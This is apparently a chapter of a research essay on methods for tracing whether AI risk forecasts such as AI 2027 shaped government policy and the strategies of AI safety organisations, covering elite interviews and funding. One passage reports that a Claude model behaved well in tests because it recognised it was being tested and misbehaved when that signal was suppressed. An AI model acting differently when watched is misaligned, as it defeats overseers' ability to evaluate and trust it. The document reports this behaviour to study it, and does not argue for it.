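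In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania noted that a quarter of respondents to the fourth survey put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no consensus to trust. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute went further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, objecting that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions. That is a fair objection to estimates without a deadline. Hubinger's 10% estimate has a deadline, but if the catastrophe has not happened by 2036, that will be only weak evidence against his estimate.

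A different objection is that talk of extinction suits the AI industry. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by claiming the evidence of harm was too weak. He argues that AI executives instead emphasize future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can handle it. His best evidence is von der Leyen's speech, in which she quoted the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. He says that a few months after the speech, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

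That sequence is consistent with his theory but doesn't prove it, just as the dates alone couldn't prove what effect AI 2027 had. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also contained new duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which is a strange result if the executives were trying to avoid regulation of their own products. In the Senate hearings that Leach studied, companies mostly made arguments about AI's benefits, its inevitability and China. If warning about extinction had been their main strategy for avoiding rules, it should have been more prominent there.

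People with opposite interests also accuse each other of exploiting the fear. David Sacks told Fox News that Coxon's warning was a coordinated media operation to scare the public and bring about onerous regulation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed the cybersecurity industry. Unlike Sacks, Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction prevents regulation. Either could be right about a particular company, but evidence that a claim helped someone doesn't show why they made it.

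A quotation shows that the speaker or speechwriter knew of the source, and suggests that someone expected it to impress the audience, but it doesn't prove that the source was the reason for the policy. Von der Leyen may have quoted the extinction statement because it had changed her mind, which would be conceptual use, or because she wanted support for plans she already had, which would be symbolic use. The statement can't have caused the original proposal for the AI Act, because the European Commission published that in April 2021, two years before the statement appeared.

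The dates are closer together in Sunak's case. His government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the statement. It announced the Bletchley summit in June, about a week after the statement, so the statement could have influenced that decision. But on 24 May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. All three men signed the statement, which came out six days later. When Sunak quoted the statement in October, he could therefore have been using it to explain a view that its signatories had already given him in person.

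## Elite interviews and what officials can report about their own reasons

Documents can't show whether the company heads or the extinction statement did more to persuade Sunak. In an elite interview, a researcher could ask him, or the advisers who prepared his meeting with the company heads and wrote his speech. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, found that 114 of the 183 process-tracing papers published in five leading journals between 2013 and 2023 drew on interviews. Press interviews are a poor substitute because reporters often don't ask the question a researcher most needs answered. Axios, for example, had Kuiken describe his AGI proposal but didn't ask where he got the idea.

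### Choosing people by their role

*Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (Tansey, 2007) argues that researchers tracing a decision should choose interviewees deliberately, not at random, because the aim is to reach the few people who know how it came about, not to represent a population. A researcher studying Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models would look for the officials who drafted it and whoever briefed Vance on Mythos. She would also need to interview people who matter only if a rival explanation is true, such as the technology leaders who reportedly called Trump before he postponed the signing.

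Job titles can mislead an interviewer about who witnessed a decision. Anatoly Dobrynin was the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but he did not witness Moscow's decision to put missiles in Cuba. As Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo point out, he took no part in the highest-level discussions and learned about the missiles only after the Americans had found them.

Researchers often reach senior people by *snowball sampling*, in which each interviewee suggests others. People are more likely to agree to an interview when a trusted colleague introduces the researcher, but relying on introductions also tends to keep her inside one network. If she starts with a staff member who admires AI 2027, he will probably send her to friends who admire it too, and ten of them may repeat a story they first heard from one another. If she follows the usual rule of stopping when new interviews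 add nothing, she will then stop too early. She can reduce the problem by starting separate chains of referrals in, say, a security agency, a congressional office and a company's lobbying team, and by asking each interviewee to name people who disagreed with him.

Interviewing people in the order of the supposed events also helps. An aide who says he passed on a forecast can name the recipient and the date, which gives the researcher a specific claim to check with the recipient. Camacho Garland (2025), in *Interviews in Process Tracing evaluations*, divided interviewing into three phases: a few early interviews to develop a plausible account, a longer round to test and revise it, and a last round to settle any remaining questions.

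Most officials will talk more freely if the researcher promises not to name them. Widner (2022), in *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, suggests that promising to return to interviewees for permission before quoting them can also make them more willing to speak, if they trust the promise. But when sources are anonymous, readers can't tell whether "a senior official" was in the room, or whether two quotations come from the same person. A researcher can number the speakers and explain how each one knew what they described, without revealing the position they held.

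### Asking about events before naming the forecast

An official who is asked "Did AI 2027 influence the order?" knows what the researcher is looking for. If the researcher instead asks how the order came about and the official mentions AI 2027 unprompted, the answer is much better evidence that the scenario had an influence.

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo describe an interview with a judge whose court had adopted new legal doctrines that favored victims of repression. The researcher suspected that human rights groups had brought this about by teaching judges international law. He first asked how the judge had thought about human rights cases in the 1990s. He planned to ask next about legal obstacles, then about what had changed the judge's mind, and last about the groups' teaching. The judge told the whole story in reply to the first question.

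The order of interview questions can affect how strong the evidence is. In a hypothetical case, an official influenced by AI 2027 has a 30% chance of mentioning it unprompted and a 60% chance of crediting it only when asked. For an official it did not influence, the chances are 3% and 40%. An unprompted mention is then 10 times as likely to come from an official it influenced as from one it did not, while credit given only when asked is 1.5 times as likely. A researcher who names the forecast in her first question can no longer get an unprompted mention, which is the stronger evidence.

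The interviewer eventually has to ask directly about the forecast and each rival explanation. If she never asks about lobbying and nobody mentions it, their silence is weak evidence about whether lobbying mattered. Widner adds that a question can influence later answers, so an official who has just spent ten minutes discussing lobbyists may give them too much weight in his next reply.

### Why testimony misleads, and what helps

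Widner cites an estimate that people can't recall about 20% of critical details after one year and 60% after five. Officials also reinterpret what they do remember. When her program's interviewers asked how useful the American military had been in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, one person called it irrelevant, because the epidemic had ended before the military's treatment centers were ready. Another interviewer first asked the speaker to think back to August and September 2014. That speaker recalled that forecasts at the time predicted more than a million infections, and that the military had prepared for them. Mythos could similarly lead officials to remember AI 2027 as more convincing than they found it in 2025. Interviewers can address this by asking what an official thought at a particular time, such as the week of Vance's interview with Douthat, and comparing the answer with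 notes or emails from that week.

Small and Cook (2021), in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, also report that people can mistake how easily they remember something for how much it influenced them. An official is more likely to remember AI 2027 by name than a briefing paper he read the same month, so he may credit AI 2027 even if the briefing paper persuaded him.

Other errors come from a wish for credit. The aide who recommended a forecast would like it to have mattered, and an official may want to seem farsighted. Researchers can interview participants separately and ask for details that a document could contradict, such as who called the meeting and which draft was discussed. In Widner's Ebola research, one source credited a visiting American health official with persuading Liberia's president to support a new system for managing the response. Records put his visit in late August 2014,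 two weeks after she had appointed the system's head. Widner suggests asking whether the first attempt to set up the system had faltered, in which case both accounts could be true. An admission that makes the speaker look bad deserves more weight. A legislator who says that he didn't know what was in his own AI bill until an aide explained a forecast to him has little reason to make that up.

Officials may instead be tempted to deny a source that has become embarrassing. Sacks called Coxon's warning a media operation, and a colleague of Sacks who had learned a lot from AI 2027 might not want to admit it. Small and Cook describe several remedies, including repeated interviews, which build trust, and questions that make an awkward answer acceptable. For example, a researcher might begin, "Many people in Washington read AI 2027, and they had very different opinions of it." That wording also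 makes it easier for someone who never opened it to say that he did, so the researcher should then ask who sent it to him.

Even an official with a perfect memory and no reason to lie may not know why he acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed psychology experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People often explain a judgment by relying on a theory of what would plausibly cause it. In one experiment, participants wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved toward the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion, while a control group remembered correctly.

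An official whom AI 2027 persuaded may sincerely insist that he always thought AI could escape human control, which could hide the forecast's influence. He might also name a well-known report that didn't affect him, because it is a plausible reason for an AI policy. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible. Officials may therefore report a famous forecast's influence correctly when it did matter, but that doesn't help a researcher recognise the cases where it didn't.

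Their conclusion may be too pessimistic for policy decisions. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treated their dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of a polarized argument over introspection. Many of the experiments relied on manipulations that participants had no reason to notice, whereas officials may argue about an order for months. Small and Cook hold that interviews can recover motives that people reflected on before acting. Even then, people tend to make their choices sound more reasonable and deliberate than they were, and to mention only one motive when they had several. The best remedy is to rely less on asking "why" and more on asking what the official proposed before and after reading the forecast. A researcher can check both answers against dated documents and ask about each possible motive in turn.

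### Sixteen policymakers on catastrophic risk

In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy about dangers to humanity as a whole. Participants included civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, along with people from civil society groups and companies. Nathan and Hyams recruited them first through trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then through snowball sampling. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. They covered the participants' work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling those dangers, what obstacles they faced, and the role of democratic processes.

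Nathan and Hyams used reflexive thematic analysis. They labelled passages in the transcripts, revised the labels as they read, and grouped them into broader themes. For example, they placed "disaster as motivator" under "reactiveness", which became part of "scepticism". The method is good at finding patterns nobody predicted, but it doesn't test one explanation against another.

Their first theme, *scepticism*, was about existing governance, not the risks. One participant who wrote AI policy was unsure how anyone would respond to an international crisis involving AI. Several participants expected governments to act only after a disaster, and one, speaking in late 2019, predicted that this would happen with pandemics. *Realism* covered the obstacles, such as competition between states and budgets that favor immediate problems. One participant compared lawmakers to single parents with three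 jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. People who worked on specific problems also tended to distrust grand new systems and prefer extending existing ones.

The third theme, *influence*, is the most useful for studying forecasts. Theoretical work had led one participant to warn decision-makers about the dangers of AGI. He thought talk of "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and "tail end risk mitigation" would fit better with ideas they already used. Another hoped that within three to five years he could tell a four-star general he worked on existential risk without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". Several pointed to speeches and articles by eminent people, such as Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay on AI. A participant who lobbied legislators described persuading a senior congressional aide, then helping him change a few words in a directive so that a significant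 sum went to ethics research. The participant said the member of Congress didn't really care about the subject.

Under *governance outside government*, participants put their hopes in professional standards, research funders and financial institutions. One wanted new bodies just below the regulators to connect regulators with scientists.

These answers suggest that officials may agree with a warning about catastrophe and still do nothing, because the warning fits no existing budget or job. If so, a forecast would be more likely to influence policy if someone translated it into terms a finance ministry recognises. The expectation that governments act only after disasters supports the capability-shock explanation. The story about the aide, a reported case of influence that bypassed the formal decision-maker, supports the forecasters' side.

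Nathan and Hyams say their sample is too small for general claims, and their snowball sampling may have favored people already worried about catastrophe. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, partly during the first year of the pandemic. People who work in policy have an interest in believing that individuals like themselves can make a difference. The lobbyist is claiming credit, though the directive's drafts could confirm the story. Nathan and Hyams asked about risks and institutions, so their study can't show whether any particular forecast changed a decision.

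### Newer studies of officials

More recent research covers what officials worry about more than where those worries came from. *Regulating AI* (2026) addresses four questions about American state policymakers: what motivates states to care about AI, which benefits and risks policymakers prioritize, how their concerns compare with those of academic researchers, and how they try to reduce the risks. The question about motives comes closest to the influence of forecasts, but it is much broader than asking officials whether a particular document changed their minds.

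*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) studied European AI governance with a Policy Delphi, which questions a panel of experts in successive rounds. The panel's top two emerging issues were the physical infrastructure behind AI, such as chips and data centers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Multiple respondents said that near- and medium-term harms to society worried them more than the long-term existential risk narrative, which they had evidently heard but were not persuaded to put first.

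*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, which can show that opinions changed but not why. None of these three studies was designed to test the influence of a named forecast.

### Questions for testing a named forecast

The questions below would suit an interview with an official who worked on the June 2026 order, where the researcher is testing for the influence of the AI 2027 scenario. The researcher should ask them in the sequence given and name the scenario only in the sixth question.

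| Question | Answer that would support influence | Answer that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How did the order come about? | He brings up the scenario himself and says what it changed | He starts with the Mythos briefing or the Biden administration's plans |
| What was your office planning to do about advanced AI in March 2025? | Nothing similar, and papers from that month agree | The same measures, which would rule out influence on the content but not on the timing |
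| What did you read or hear while working on it, and who gave it to you? | The scenario, in an email that predates his first proposal | Company material, or the scenario only after he had settled his position |
| Did early drafts contain anything that you later dropped? | A rule for models that companies use internally to build better AI | Only cybersecurity measures |
| What did Mythos, the companies and the earlier plans each contribute? | They helped, but he had already proposed action before Mythos because of something he read | The Mythos briefing was enough to persuade him |
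| Many people in Washington saw AI 2027, and many didn't. Did it come up in your work? | Yes, at a meeting that a colleague separately remembers | No, and colleagues interviewed separately agree |
| What would have happened if nobody had published it? | A later or different order, and someone who opposed the change agrees | The same order in the same month |

A vague "yes" to the sixth question would show only that the official had come across the scenario. The answer to the last question is a guess, so it deserves less weight than a plan dated before the scenario came out.

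## Short timelines as a stated reason for changing strategy

AI safety organisations often publish their reasons for changing strategy, which officials seldom do. Several have said they changed partly because AGI may be only a few years away. They wrote these announcements close to the time of the decision, so memory is less of a problem than in an interview years later. But they were writing for donors, staff and possible recruits, and had reason to choose the explanation that would appeal most to them.

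### Telling a cause from an explanation

An organisation's *stated reason* for a decision can be sincere without being the cause, because the organisation might have made the same decision anyway. Suppose an institute runs out of promising research ideas while its staff come to believe that AGI is five years away. If it then takes up lobbying, it can sincerely give short timelines as its reason, but it would have dropped the research without them.

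Four signs help to show whether short timelines caused a change in strategy or were only given as the reason for it. First, the belief should come before the change. If an institute has expected AGI within ten years since 2015, that expectation alone can't explain a new plan in 2025, because something else must have changed in the meantime. Second, the organisation should have to give something up, as it does when it closes a popular programme rather than relabelling existing work. Such a sacrifice shows that the organisation was serious, though not which of its reasons was decisive.

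The third sign is that short timelines favor the new plan and other reasons don't, as when an organisation drops work that would produce results only in fifteen years. The last and most informative sign is that the organisation reconsiders the plan when its timelines lengthen. If it had changed its plan because of money or failed research, it would have no reason to reconsider when the forecast changed.

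Even if short timelines caused an organization to change its strategy, its staff may have based those timelines on using the latest models rather than on a published forecast. A researcher therefore also needs to know where the timelines came from.

### What the organisations announced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was best known for technical alignment research, which studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

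80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, had covered many causes. On 20 March 2025, it announced that it would concentrate on the transition to AGI (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It explained the change in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025).

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to try to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved to narrower problems on which it could measure progress. Neel Nanda presented the change in a talk dated 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

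The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, described much larger and faster giving in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Organisation | Date | Old plan | New plan | Reason given | Source of its timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Changed in 2023, announced in 2024 | Alignment research | Policy and communications first | Less hope of a technical solution "in time", more hope of persuading the public | Observed models and its own staff poll |
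| 80,000 Hours | March 2025 | Career advice on many causes | Focus on AGI | AGI by 2030 is "plausible", and laws and norms are not yet set | Its own analysis of AI inputs and recent progress |
| Google DeepMind's team | Late 2025 | Reverse-engineering networks | Problems with measurable results | Disappointing progress, better models to study, possibly short timelines | None named |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 and 2026 | $168 million for AI safety in 2024 | Over $1 billion in 2026, with faster decisions | Transformative AI may come soon, and new donors are coming | Observed models and company revenue, alongside experts' changing views |

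### Failed research

MIRI gave up on its main research programme well before it changed strategy. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for something better. This admission makes the later announcement more believable, because an organisation using short timelines to cover up a failure would be unlikely to draw attention to it.

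The phrase "in time" combines a belief about how fast alignment research is going with a belief about how long it has left. Research that needs fifty years would come too late if AGI is ten years away but might not if it is a century away. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in the fall of 2023, and their median estimate was nine years. But MIRI wrote that it already had short timelines before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of its staff more pessimistic, so its timelines alone can't explain why it changed strategy in 2023.

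The public's reaction better explains why the change came in 2023. That March, Yudkowsky published an article in Time calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI had not expected such interest. If politicians had ignored the subject, the same nine years would have given MIRI little reason to prefer lobbying to research. MIRI had also changed its main focus around 2003, 2006, 2013 and 2017, so another change in 2023 doesn't need an unusual explanation.

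Others have reached MIRI's conclusion for reasons that depend less on timelines. The head of the think tank CeSIA argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the world's influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The essay also warns that a catastrophe may be only a few years away, but someone who expected it in thirty years could still accept the main argument.

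The DeepMind team said unusually clearly which of its beliefs the new approach depended on. It considered AGI within two to five years likely enough to value work that would produce results by then. But it also wrote that frequent checks on progress would matter "even if AGI is 20 years away", and that either reason alone was enough to justify some of the approach. By this account, short timelines contributed to the change, but much of it would have happened without them.

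The team's experience with *sparse autoencoders* supports that reading. These tools are meant to break a model's internal activity into concepts a person can understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them, expecting among other things that classifiers built from these concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part they didn't. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

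New models also gave Google DeepMind's team something better to study. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time because it detected that it was being tested and behaved well. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the signal by comparing two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team took this as a model for its own work. Earlier systems had rarely shown such behavior, so researchers could not have done the experiment on them, whatever their timelines.

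### Money and people

The effect of shorter timelines is harder to isolate for Coefficient Giving because its money and its sense of urgency grew together. It committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure, and then $352 million in August 2026 alone. In its announcement, it gave shorter timelines as the first reason and an expected wave of new donations as the second. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reported an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and named Coefficient as one of the two main vehicles expected for that money.

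Funding also grew outside AI safety, as would be expected if more available money explained the whole increase. AI safety grants are on track to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while biosecurity grants have already risen from $30 million to more than $150 million, with part of the year left. Coefficient also gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds global health charities. This growth doesn't rule out an effect of short timelines, since expected advances in AI may make biosecurity more urgent, and the commentary *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* attributes that gift partly to short timelines. Progress in AI is a confounder because it raises both the value of AI companies and people's expectations of AGI.

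Changes in how Coefficient works are better evidence that timelines mattered than the amount it gives. In 2025 it set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, which a foundation that only had more money would not need. It also closed a request for proposals. A recruitment post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explains that "as our AI timelines shorten", staff had moved toward finding founders for organisations that don't yet exist, and could not also run the request. The post was trying to attract applicants, so its author had a reason to stress urgency, but the explanation is more credible because Coefficient gave up a source of grant applications.

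It is less clear whether short timelines explain faster approvals. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A foundation would want to move that quickly if it expected AGI soon, but also if it had too much money and too few staff.

Funding could also have influenced 80,000 Hours. Coefficient is its largest funder, with more than $20 million in donations up to 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours*. Coefficient may have encouraged the change, or it may have kept supporting people who already shared its views. A grant agreement from before March 2025 that required a focus on AI would be evidence of encouragement, but no such agreement is public.

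The timing suggests that shorter timelines affected when 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and many of its staff already considered it their priority, so their concern about AI does not explain why the change came nine years later. Their belief that AGI could come by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, better explains the timing. The organisation stopped writing new articles on unrelated causes and did less to build the effective altruism community, acknowledging that the change was a bet that might not pay off. It still went ahead with a printed career guide because the guide was nearly finished and already had a book deal.

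Staff changes explain little where there is evidence. Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive at about the time of its new strategy, as MIRI noted in its April 2024 newsletter, but he had been its chief operating officer, and Yudkowsky's article in Time came out months before the appointment. Replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team described new teams for communications and technical governance and "much less" alignment research. This suggests that MIRI changed its staff to suit the plan. One colleague disagreed in a note within the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. There is also no sign that a cash crisis forced the change, since MIRI had about two years of reserves at the end of 2024.

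### Where the dates came from

MIRI, 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and the DeepMind team all mentioned short timelines, but none of them gave Biological Anchors, *Situational Awareness* or AI 2027 as its reason. AI 2027 came out two weeks after 80,000 Hours announced its new focus, so the published scenario can't have caused that decision. A draft of it might have, as might *Situational Awareness*, which had been available for nine months.

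The most detailed account of a change in timelines comes from Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking, who attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of the models. The announcement adds that people who took short timelines seriously "are looking increasingly correct", which credits forecasters with being right, but on evidence that came from the models.

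MIRI did cite one document discussed earlier, the extinction statement of May 2023, as a sign that others had begun to take the danger seriously, which made a campaign look more promising. A published warning can therefore affect an organisation's strategy without changing what anyone there believes about AI.

The lack of citations is only mild evidence against the forecasts' influence, because people in these organisations know many of the forecasters and read their work. Coefficient's announcement says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, but names none of them.

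### A grant that credits AI 2027

One small grant has a much clearer record. Scott Alexander announced $30,000 for Bengusu Ozcan in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). Her team at the Center for Future Generations produces scenarios similar to AI 2027 in Europe and explains them to EU policymakers. Alexander wrote that he and his fellow grantmakers "were encouraged by the reception" of AI 2027 in the United States. The grant helps pay for the team's facilities, administration and a quantitative dashboard to accompany the scenarios.

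This is good evidence of instrumental use, since the grantmaker named the document and the choice it supported. But the scenario's reception, rather than its dates, encouraged him. Someone who thought superintelligence was twenty years away could have made the same grant after noticing that politicians will read a story about AI.

Alexander was also not a neutral judge of that reception, because he had rewritten AI 2027 for its authors. He later stressed that he was not an employee of the AI Futures Project and would step back from writing for its blog, according to passages collected in the archive page *AI Futures Project*. His involvement makes it more likely that he would have favored scenario work however it was received, though it doesn't make the stated reason false.

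It is less clear whether the grant depended on AI 2027. In the same round, which funded 42 of 654 applications, Astral Codex Ten gave $65,000 to Good Ancestors Australia for AI policy work, citing the group's record with members of parliament and their staff. Alexander was evidently willing to fund this sort of outreach without the example of AI 2027. AI 2027 may have led him to fund scenarios rather than something more conventional. But Ozcan's team was already working on its scenarios, so the grant probably expanded the project rather than creating it.

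### When the forecasters moved their dates back

The AI 2027 team moved its dates later during 2025, which gave these organisations a chance to reconsider, but none appears to have announced a return to its old plan. The DeepMind team published its new approach while the forecasters were still moving their dates later, and Coefficient doubled its AI safety giving that year. Alexander said in February 2026 that the AI Futures Project had expected AGI early when everyone else thought it was far off, and was now lengthening its timelines just as others came to expect AGI soon. If so, these organisations were not taking their dates from AI 2027.

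This does not show that the organisations never believed in short timelines. 80,000 Hours had claimed only that AGI by 2030 was plausible, and a forecaster whose median moves from 2028 to late 2029 can still agree. A revision to 2045 would have been a much better test of the organisations' beliefs. They also had little time to respond before the forecasters shortened their timelines in April 2026.

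80,000 Hours said that it would have a fairly high threshold for changing course, would look for signs that the plan was failing, and would revisit its priorities after 2025. A forum commenter, untanglerfish, asked for a more specific promise to return to broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would have made the commitment easier to check, because outsiders could have told whether the plan still depended on the organization's belief in short timelines.

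### Whether to plan for short timelines

An organisation that acts on a near date may neglect what would matter if AGI comes later. The research group Forethought set out this worry in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it called a rough research note. It compared futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asked in which of them a given effort would do the most good. It called this the effort's *leverage*. For work to prevent AI from seizing control:

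**leverage = reduction in the probability of an AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover**

Forethought estimated that the second term is 30–50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a fast and early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The term is lower for 2045 than for 2035, since authoritarian countries may have more influence by then.

Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points if the date is 2027 but by only 1 point if it is 2035, and the later future is worth 1.4 times as much. Her leverage is then 2 × 1 = 2 for 2027 and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 for 2035. If she gives 2027 a 10% chance and 2035 a 30% chance, the expected benefits are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, so she should prepare for 2035 even though her leverage is greater for 2027. All these figures are invented except the 1.4, which lies within Forethought's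 range.

Longer timelines also give a movement more time to grow. Forethought estimated that the effective altruism community had grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources by two to six between 2027 and 2035. Outreach to students and support for junior politicians also take years to have an effect. But governments will probably spend more on the problem by 2035, leaving less for a small community to add. Forethought concluded that people already able to work on preventing takeover should concentrate on the nearer dates, that funders should look somewhat further ahead, and that work to improve the future in other ways matters most if AGI is more than ten years away.

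Another essay, Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AGI will arrive, and that people who want the transition to go well should spread their work over a range of dates. A commenter on LessWrong agreed about the uncertainty but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay was that work aimed at near dates tends to remain useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at distant dates is less useful if it comes early. For example, a method for detecting deception in today's models may still help in 2040, but a student recruited today may not be ready by 2028.

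This reply is weaker for basic science. A critic of the DeepMind team's announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team accepted that curiosity-driven research sometimes leads to discoveries that focused work would miss, and wanted part of the field to continue it. But it argued that researchers already enjoy such work and do too much of it. That claim is about how the field now divides its effort, so it could be right even if AGI is decades away.

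Coefficient spreads the risk across its teams. Its short-timelines team plans for the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Its head of AI grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines are long. A small institute has less room to hedge. When 80,000 Hours stopped investigating careers outside AI, it acknowledged that those causes would get less attention and invited others to start organisations to cover them.

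## Laboratory plans and forecasts written by insiders

The organisations that changed strategy mostly based their timelines on the AI models they were using. The companies that build those models have their own plans. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI before publishing *Situational Awareness*, as did Kokotajlo before publishing AI 2027. If OpenAI's plans resemble their forecasts, either may have influenced the other.

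### Which way the influence ran

*Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect is really the cause. A forecast may match a laboratory's plan because its author knew the plan.

Aschenbrenner's central argument, as Interactive Brokers summarises it, was that AI models could do the work of AI researchers by around 2027. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The similar dates don't show that OpenAI adopted his timetable, because it had published the idea, with a deadline in 2027, eleven months before his essays appeared. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to study how to keep AI safe once it was smarter than the people building it. OpenAI set the goal of building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and gave itself four years to solve the wider problem. Aschenbrenner had worked on that team.

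Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AGI project also had a precedent at OpenAI. In a July 2017 email to Elon Musk, co-founder Greg Brockman sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company to a "government project (when: ??)", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI six years later and may never have heard of the email, but OpenAI's leaders can't have got the idea from his essays.

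He wrote that the essays drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. He could have learned what the laboratories expected from gossip, without seeing a confidential document. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected fast progress before he joined OpenAI. In August 2021, he posted a year-by-year story of AI development up to 2026. Working at OpenAI may still have changed the dates he predicted.

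The forecasters and the company may also have reached similar dates separately, by extrapolating the same trends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dates had a 50% chance of falling within a year of each other if either OpenAI or Aschenbrenner copied the other, and a 40% chance if both followed the trends. The match would then be no help in determining who copied whom, and it would favor copying in either direction over the shared trends by only 1.25 to 1. A dated planning document would be much more useful. If OpenAI had already chosen 2028 in a memo from early 2024, the essays can't be the source of the date. A memo from that July that moved the date earlier and had the essays attached would be nearly conclusive evidence that they influenced it.

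Reverse causation also makes agreement between forecasts weaker evidence. *Situational Awareness*, AI 2027 and OpenAI's plan may all reflect the opinion of one company's staff, so they may not be three independent reasons to expect automated research soon.

### A target is not a forecast

A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a target is what an organisation will try to achieve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as a target. It reports "strong progress" toward that target but gives no probability of meeting it. The Information, however, had called the date a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

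A company could sensibly set a target of March 2028 while privately giving itself a 30% chance of meeting it, since an ambitious deadline may speed up the work and attract recruits. A forecaster who gave the same odds but published March 2028 as her median would be misleading her readers. Outsiders therefore shouldn't treat OpenAI's target as its forecast.

Setting a target can also help a laboratory reach it. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that OpenAI had made the project its "North Star" and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability. A forecaster outside the company would have had to persuade someone before her forecast could affect staffing.

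OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its targets. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first, an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The definition allows for this, but someone who had predicted an intern able to work alone for days could fairly say that OpenAI had not built one.

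### What the founders wrote in 2015

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission made public many of the founders' private emails, which companies rarely release. The founders wrote them before anyone knew whether OpenAI would succeed, so hindsight can't have distorted them.

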